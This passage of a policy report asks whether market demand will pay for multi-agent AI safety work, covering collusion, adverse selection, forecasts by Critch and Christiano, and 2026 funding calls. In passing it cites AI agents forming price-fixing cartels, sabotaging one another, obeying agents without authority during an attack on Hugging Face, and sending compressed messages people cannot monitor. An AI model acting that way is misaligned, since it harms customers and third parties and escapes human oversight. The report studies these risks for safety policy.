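A market can sometimes fund shared safety work without outside help. Suppose an identity check costs $60,000 and would save each of the 20 sellers on a marketplace $10,000. No seller would buy it alone, but the marketplace can buy it and add $3,000 to each seller's fee. On an open network, nobody can collect that fee.

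Cartels reverse the incentive, because an agent that fixes prices earns its owner more money at the expense of the owner's customers, who did not choose the agent.

### What customers can see

Customers may not notice a loss even when they bear all of it. Participants in Project Deal who had weaker negotiating agents apparently didn't notice theirs. Rare errors are also hard to notice, because a single firm may run too few jobs to compare vendors. Suppose one vendor's agents make a serious mistake in 0.1% of jobs and another's in 0.2%. A firm that runs 1,200 jobs a year would see about one mistake a year with the better vendor and two or three with the worse one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would need about 23,500 jobs with each vendor, which is almost 20 years of work per vendor at that rate. A developer whose agents handle a million jobs a month could collect that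 many in a day, but it would also need to find out about the mistakes.

If buyers can't tell careful vendors from careless ones, the careful ones may go out of business, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose a careful vendor's agent is worth $120 a month to a buyer and costs $110 to provide, while a careless vendor's agent is worth $80 and costs $60. With equal numbers of each, a buyer who can't distinguish them will pay at most $100. Careful vendors then lose at least $10 on every sale, so they either leave the market or cut back on safety.

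Published test results would help buyers tell the better vendor from the worse one. A warranty could also help, because a promise to pay $1,000 for each serious mistake costs the better vendor about $1 per job and the worse one about $2. Both remedies work best for mistakes that somebody eventually discovers. A buyer who never finds out that the agent paid too much can't claim on the warranty.

### Whether paying gets results

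A customer who wants a problem fixed may still have little influence over the developer. The research agenda for a 2026 funding call by the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners warns that protocols for agents, such as A2A, "tend to prioritise utility over security". Businesses adopt the protocol that others already use, which makes it hard to replace.

Suppose a shop earns $10 a month from each shopping agent it can reach. The established protocol reaches 1,000 agents. A safer new protocol reaches only 100, but it would save the shop $2,000 a month in fraud. The shop gains $10,000 a month with the established protocol and would gain $3,000 with the new one, so it doesn't switch. If all 1,000 agents moved to the new protocol, the shop would gain $12,000 a month, but no shop can make them move on its own. The funders therefore favour strengthening existing protocols over building replacements.

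Customers also weigh safety against other things they want from agents. Someone who buys an agent to save time may switch off the approval step that would have prevented a bad purchase. That choice is reasonable if the buyer alone bears the risk, but not if a mistake could damage somebody else's property.

### When customers' wishes and safety coincide

Some work makes agents both more useful and safer, although the same feature can also create a new danger.

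| What customers want | How it helps safety | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that coordinate well | Fewer clashes and less sabotage | The same skill helps agents collude |
| Resistance to cheats | Agents are harder to manipulate | Training for it may also teach agents to cheat |
| Subagents that follow instructions | The orchestrator stays in control | Subagents may obey agents with no authority |
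| Short, cheap messages between agents | Less communication to go wrong | People may be unable to read them |
| Detailed logs | Investigators can trace mistakes | Logs can expose private information |

Anderson points out that training agents to work within limits on tokens and turns pushes them to communicate efficiently, which may make their messages harder for people to interpret and monitor. This danger is easy to overlook because a customer would see only a smaller bill. The developer would have to make readable messages an explicit goal of training, even when shorter ones work just as well.

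The argument that commercial demand will pay for safety work is easiest to make for logs, since a company needs them to repair its own system. But a company has less reason to make its logs useful to outsiders, especially if they might show that it was at fault. Commercial demand is therefore less likely to produce a shared log format for investigations across companies than a good log viewer.

### Three questions for each kind of failure

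A reader can test whether the optimistic argument holds for a given failure by asking who it harms, whether they can see the harm, and whether they can make the developer act.

| Failure | Who bears the cost? | Can they see it? | Can they make the developer act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed teamwork inside one company | The company running the agents | Usually, from late work and large bills | Yes, by paying for a better product or switching |
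| Unnoticed bad deals | The principal with the weaker agent | Rarely, without other offers to compare | Only if someone publishes comparisons |
| Cartels | Buyers, while the agents' owners profit | Rarely, from prices alone | Seldom; regulators have more power |
| Harm to third parties | People and firms outside the deal | They see the damage but often not its cause | Mainly through courts or publicity |
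| Failures across many firms | Everyone who depends on those firms | Often only afterwards | Seldom, because each customer has too little at stake |

Commercial demand is strong in the first row and much weaker in the others. Of these, bad deals are the most likely to improve, because a magazine or a rival developer could earn money by comparing negotiating agents. Cartels and harm to outsiders are less likely to improve, because the people harmed are not the ones buying the agent.

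Commercial demand may not pay enough to prevent failures that hit many firms at once, even though every firm is a paying customer. Suppose most hauliers in a region use agents running on the same model, and a faulty update stops them all for a day. If only one haulier had stopped, shops would have switched to its rivals. When all of them stop, shops run out of food, but each haulier keeps its customers because they have nowhere else to go. So a failure that harms the public more can cost each firm less, which gives firms less reason to pay for a backup running on a different model. Anderson thinks AI companies and outside evaluators still underestimate failures that affect many agents at once.

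### Critch's forecast

*Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety*, a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, considers which safety research companies would pay for. He distinguishes consumer demand, which this report calls commercial demand, from governance demand, which is social and political pressure on companies to produce or prevent effects on society. For example, a customer may want an assistant that obeys instructions, while the public may want assurance that millions of obedient assistants won't damage the economy.

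Critch scored ten research areas on how much they would help prevent AI risks as serious as human extinction, and on their past, present and expected future neglect. He describes the scores as entirely subjective. Six sets of them appear below.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning people's preferences | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
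| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Computational social choice (methods for group decisions) | 7/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its output) | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together by rewarding what they achieve. Critch expected the field to grow because agents that train against one another give each other a steady supply of new challenges. He doubted the field would do much for safety, because its most likely use was to help companies deploy "fleets of rapidly interacting machines". He thought the most promising work was on getting separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings. Such work could prevent destructive conflicts,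 but it could also help machines cooperate in ways that exclude people.

His argument depends partly on scale. If an AI system performs an operation a million times, each one has to be about 99.99994% safe for there to be even a 55% chance that none causes a disaster. A customer who needs only 1,000 operations might be satisfied with 99.99%, which gives a 90% chance of no failure. But a thousand such customers would together see about 100 failures, so a product can be safe enough for each customer without being safe enough for society.

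Better products can also increase total risk by encouraging companies to use more of them. If research halves each agent's failure rate and companies respond by running four times as many agents, the number of failures doubles. The number of pairs of agents that could interact grows about sixteenfold.

Critch also expects companies to fix problems they could cause alone before problems that arise between their agents and another company's, because harm is easier to punish under the law when one party is responsible.

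He thinks some of what companies want is useful for safety. He gave interpretability 8/10 for helpfulness and expected companies to fund it, because understanding a model speeds up product development. But he wrote that he might lose enthusiasm if all the work served commercial or military aims. An area can therefore attract a lot of money while the questions that matter most for public safety remain neglected.

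Critch proposes doing research before the public demands it. Companies can plausibly call a rule against collusion impossible to follow if a method for detecting collusion is ten years away, but that excuse is harder to defend once a working method exists. But some governance demands need no new research. Makers of medical devices already have to document how they develop and test their products, and regulators can keep a device off the market if the records are inadequate. A government could demand similar records from companies that deploy agents.

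### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, questioned the assumption that companies would use better safety methods only to release products sooner. Suppose a company scores its agent out of ten for reliability and for speed. If it releases the agent as soon as reliability reaches 8, research on reliability brings the release forward, but customers get the same reliability as before. If it instead releases the agent when the two scores add up to 14, the research might lead it to release a slower but more reliable agent, which scores 9 for reliability and 5 for speed instead of 7 on each.

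Real companies probably do some of both. Anthropic gave up some of Claude Opus 4.8's business skill when it left out training that had contributed to dishonesty. This fits Christiano's idea that developers trade one quality against another, but one case can't show how often they do so or whether they would accept a larger commercial loss.

Christiano also argued that work on individual systems reduces risk directly. If developers can control what their AI systems try to do, those systems are less likely to do things nobody wants. Well-behaved systems could then help people negotiate agreements and improve institutions. He thought improving institutions was extremely important but doubted computer scientists were the best people to do it.

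The disagreement became more concrete after Critch's follow-up essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In one of its stories, automated organisations trade with one another and give people free homes and food. People are delighted, but the organisations keep expanding production until they use up resources that humans need to survive. No organisation causes the disaster alone, because each is responding to competition from the others.

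Christiano replied that an organisation whose actions lead to its own shareholders' deaths is misaligned in the ordinary sense. He argued that companies and governments have strong reasons to prevent that, so standard work on individual systems should help. The opposing view is that each board might give its automated managers a little more freedom to keep up with competitors, while wishing that every board would stop. This is a social dilemma, so better management tools for each board might only make boards grant that freedom faster.

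How much caution hurts competitiveness is therefore crucial. Christiano thought the effect would be small. He gave the example of someone who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. In a simple model where the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the share would fall by only 31%.

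The example suggests that a company could spend a few per cent more on safety without quickly losing its position. It is weaker evidence about delay. A company that releases its agent six months after a competitor may lose customers who never return. Safety work done alongside product development is therefore easier to sustain than work that delays a release.

### How the forecast compares with 2026

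Critch's forecast that multi-agent training would become popular looks right so far. Developers train models to work as subagents, and Anderson expects more complex training as companies prepare agents for larger tasks. OpenAI also ran tens of thousands of agents on a single cybersecurity test, so the fleets Critch imagined now exist. But much of the interest seems to come from wanting to divide up large jobs, whereas Critch emphasised agents that create training challenges for one another.

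Interest in safety has grown as well. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for its PhD fellowship, 35% more than in 2025. The foundation accepted 14 applicants. One new fellow will study how agents coordinate covertly, and another will build a test environment with decoy agents that probe for collusion. The number of applications measures interest rather than useful results, and some growth is normal in a programme's second year.

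A research area can be crowded while its safety questions are neglected. For example, system cards still include more tests of how well agents work together than tests of their conduct. A neglect score of 0/10 for multi-agent training in 2030 would therefore not mean that companies had solved collusion or harm to outsiders.

The evidence on helpfulness is mixed. Subagent training may have made OpenAI's agents more likely to obey one another during the attack on Hugging Face, which supports Critch's concern. But Anthropic's newer models reached a truce more often than its older ones did when given conflicting orders, so commercial progress can apparently reduce some conflicts.

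### What the funders expect the market to miss

In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA and Google.org (Google's charitable arm) announced a joint call for research on the safety of agents that belong to different organisations. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (Google DeepMind, 2026) puts the total funding at up to $10 million but does not give each funder's share.

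The Cooperative AI Foundation says the funders expect market forces to solve some problems while others "fall through the gaps". To meet the "philanthropic fit" selection criterion, applicants have to identify a failure of markets, coordination or incentives that makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem they propose to work on.

Better locks for one company's coding agents would probably fail this criterion. A method for detecting collusion from several companies' partial records is more likely to pass, because no one company would receive most of the benefit. Agent identity is harder to judge, because payment companies will pay to know whose agent is buying something but may have little interest in helping a bystander trace an agent that harmed them.

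The call covers four areas:

- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces;
- the science of how groups of agents behave;
- the security of identity, reputation and other shared infrastructure;
- oversight and control of agents already in use.

Companies can join a project but cannot lead one. The grants directory Granted AI lists commercial product development among the exclusions, along with proposals that apply a standard tool, such as blockchain identity, without addressing anything specific to AI agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's general guidance, copied on another Granted AI page, the foundation tries to avoid funding work that would probably happen soon anyway. Research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents is therefore unlikely to qualify.

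This reasoning guards against a charity paying for a test that a company would have run anyway, in which case the company can spend the money it saves on its product. But it is hard to judge in advance whether companies will fund the work, because a problem that no customers pay to solve today may matter to many of them once agents deal with strangers more often.

The sums are large for this field. The Cooperative AI Foundation began with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, according to Granted AI. The foundation lists an earlier grant of £166,370 to the University of Oxford to help set up a laboratory and add a postdoctoral researcher. The new call offers up to $300,000 for smaller projects and up to $1 million for larger ones, each lasting one or two years. Its $10 million total would pay for ten projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000.

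Even the largest grant could not pay for one run the size of OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes equations, so university researchers will have to use smaller groups of agents, cheaper models, or computing power that a company provides. Schmidt Sciences also pays for long projects one year at a time and doesn't guarantee later payments, which could make it hard to run tests over several generations of models.

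Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to announce decisions in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's blog listed no awards as of 26 October, and there was no public sign of any by early December. Outsiders therefore cannot yet judge which gaps the money will fill. The call has not necessarily failed, since the funders may have told applicants privately.

Other funders support related work on a smaller scale. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* seeks practical projects on the security of multi-agent systems, including protection for people with less power in multi-agent interactions. Sales may not reflect these people's needs, because they have the least to spend.

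### What companies publish and fund

Companies pay for some safety work that customers have not obviously asked for. Anthropic published experiments in which its agents formed cartels and sabotaged one another. OpenAI added tests of unwanted communication to a system card less than two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Google DeepMind cites its own research on systems of agents and on traps adversaries can set for them.

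Several motives could explain these examples. Employees may care about the risks, executives may want to avoid regulation, and researchers may need to understand agents before selling more of them. OpenAI's tests followed a public incident that harmed another company, so embarrassment may have mattered more than sales. A similar problem that stayed inside the laboratory might have received less attention.

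A large developer also has more reason than a small one to protect the wider system. A company whose models run 40% of the agents in a market may bear a larger share of the loss from a general decline in trust (*s* in the formula above) than a company with 1%. This could help explain why Google helps fund research that its competitors can use. But a dominant company might prefer standards that suit its own products, so the grants are most useful if independent researchers can publish results it dislikes.

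Developers also pay for outside research through an industry body. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million. The fund's grantees include a University of Toronto project on whether sanctions can regulate groups of language-model agents. The announcement also lists projects on cybersecurity and on agents that could help someone cause large-scale harm, so not all of the money goes to multi-agent safety.

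Some grants also bring business to the company that funds them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project for safety research on models that anyone can download. The company pays in credits for its product, Tinker. The credits probably cost it less than their face value, and the researchers learn to use Tinker. Paying in credits favours questions that researchers can study with Tinker, though it doesn't make the research less valuable. The programme is not specifically about groups of agents.

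None of these announcements includes a company's internal spending on multi-agent safety, so we can't tell from outside grants whether philanthropists are filling a small gap or funding most of the field. Even an internal budget could be misleading, because if a team reduces clashes between coding agents, a company could count all of that team's salaries as safety spending, even though it would have hired the same people to improve the product.

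### What else could create demand

Changing who pays for failures can turn a problem that customers ignore into one they will pay to solve. In the delivery example, a $300,000 safeguard saved the firm only $100,000 because the firm bore 20% of the losses. If liability law raised the firm's share to 70%, the safeguard would save it $350,000 and be worth buying. This works only if injured people can prove who was responsible and if the firm has enough money to pay them.

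Insurance could put a price on the risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer sees claims from many companies, so it can notice rare failures that a single company would miss, and it can charge less to companies with good safeguards. But companies usually insure only against losses they would otherwise bear, so a company that isn't liable for harm to outsiders has little reason to buy cover for it.

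Failures that hit many firms at once are also difficult to insure. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If a shared model makes them all fail together, the expected payout is still $10 million, but there is a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. An insurer might exclude such failures or limit how many customers can depend on one model, and either response would at least make the danger visible.

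Procurement rules let a large buyer demand evidence that small customers could not obtain. A government could refuse to buy agents unless the developer has tested them with other companies' agents and published the results. Once the developer has paid for those tests, its other customers can use the results too. A government can also ask about harm to outsiders, which a private buyer might ignore. However, developers may prepare for the required tests without improving their agents' behavior in other situations.

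In its September memo, the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends incentives of these kinds and looks to financial markets and autonomous vehicles for lessons. The comparison with finance seems especially useful for failures across many firms, since banks can each appear safe while depending on the same assets.

Regulation can put pressure on companies when customers and insurers won't. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* welcomes the European Union's code of practice because it ties safety commitments to the binding AI Act. The article also warns that market incentives are pushing companies to deploy faster than regulators are introducing rules. A general duty to manage risk may do little about the risks from groups of agents unless regulators specify which group behaviours a company has to test.

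Regulation can also protect established companies from competition, because the fixed cost of an audit is hardest for small sellers to afford. Rules based on an agent's powers and the number of people it affects would burden small sellers less. A rule that covers only the largest developers would be simpler, but it could miss a smaller company whose agents control something important.

### How to tell whether safety work is lasting

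Safety work is sustained if it continues after grants end and public attention fades. It is displaced if commercial projects take the people, computing power or attention that would have gone to problems nobody pays to solve. Several kinds of evidence could distinguish the two.

| Evidence | A sign that the work is sustained | A sign that it is displaced |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Companies repeat group conduct tests and publish bad results | Capability tests grow while conduct tests disappear |
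| Staff and computing power | Teams studying harm to outsiders grow with deployment | Their members move to making agents faster or cheaper |
| Release decisions | A failed group test delays or changes a product | Companies run the tests only after release |
| Outside research | Independent teams can test current models together | Researchers can study only old or isolated models |
| Later funding calls | Companies have taken over earlier projects | The same gaps appear again |

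Total safety spending can be misleading on its own. Suppose a company's spending on multi-agent research rises from $10 million to $100 million, while the share that goes to safety falls from 30% to 10%. Safety spending has still grown, from $3 million to $10 million. Whether that is enough depends on how much the danger has grown. If the company also runs a hundred times as many agents, its safety spending per agent has fallen by about 97%.

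Release decisions are more informative than budgets because they show what a company will give up for safety. If a company finds that its agents form cartels and delays a profitable product to fix the agents, it has put safety ahead of some revenue. If it publishes the finding but releases the product unchanged, it has only informed the public. Outsiders rarely see these decisions, so auditors would need the test results and the dates managers received them.

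The funders of the 2026 call could also test their judgement about what the market will miss by checking, two years later, whether companies had done the work described in proposals that narrowly failed to win a grant. If companies had built most of the proposed collusion detectors anyway, later calls could leave that problem to the market. If they had built almost none, the case for public or charitable money would be stronger. The funders would need to compare projects of similar quality, since a weak proposal may go unbuilt for reasons unrelated to commercial demand.
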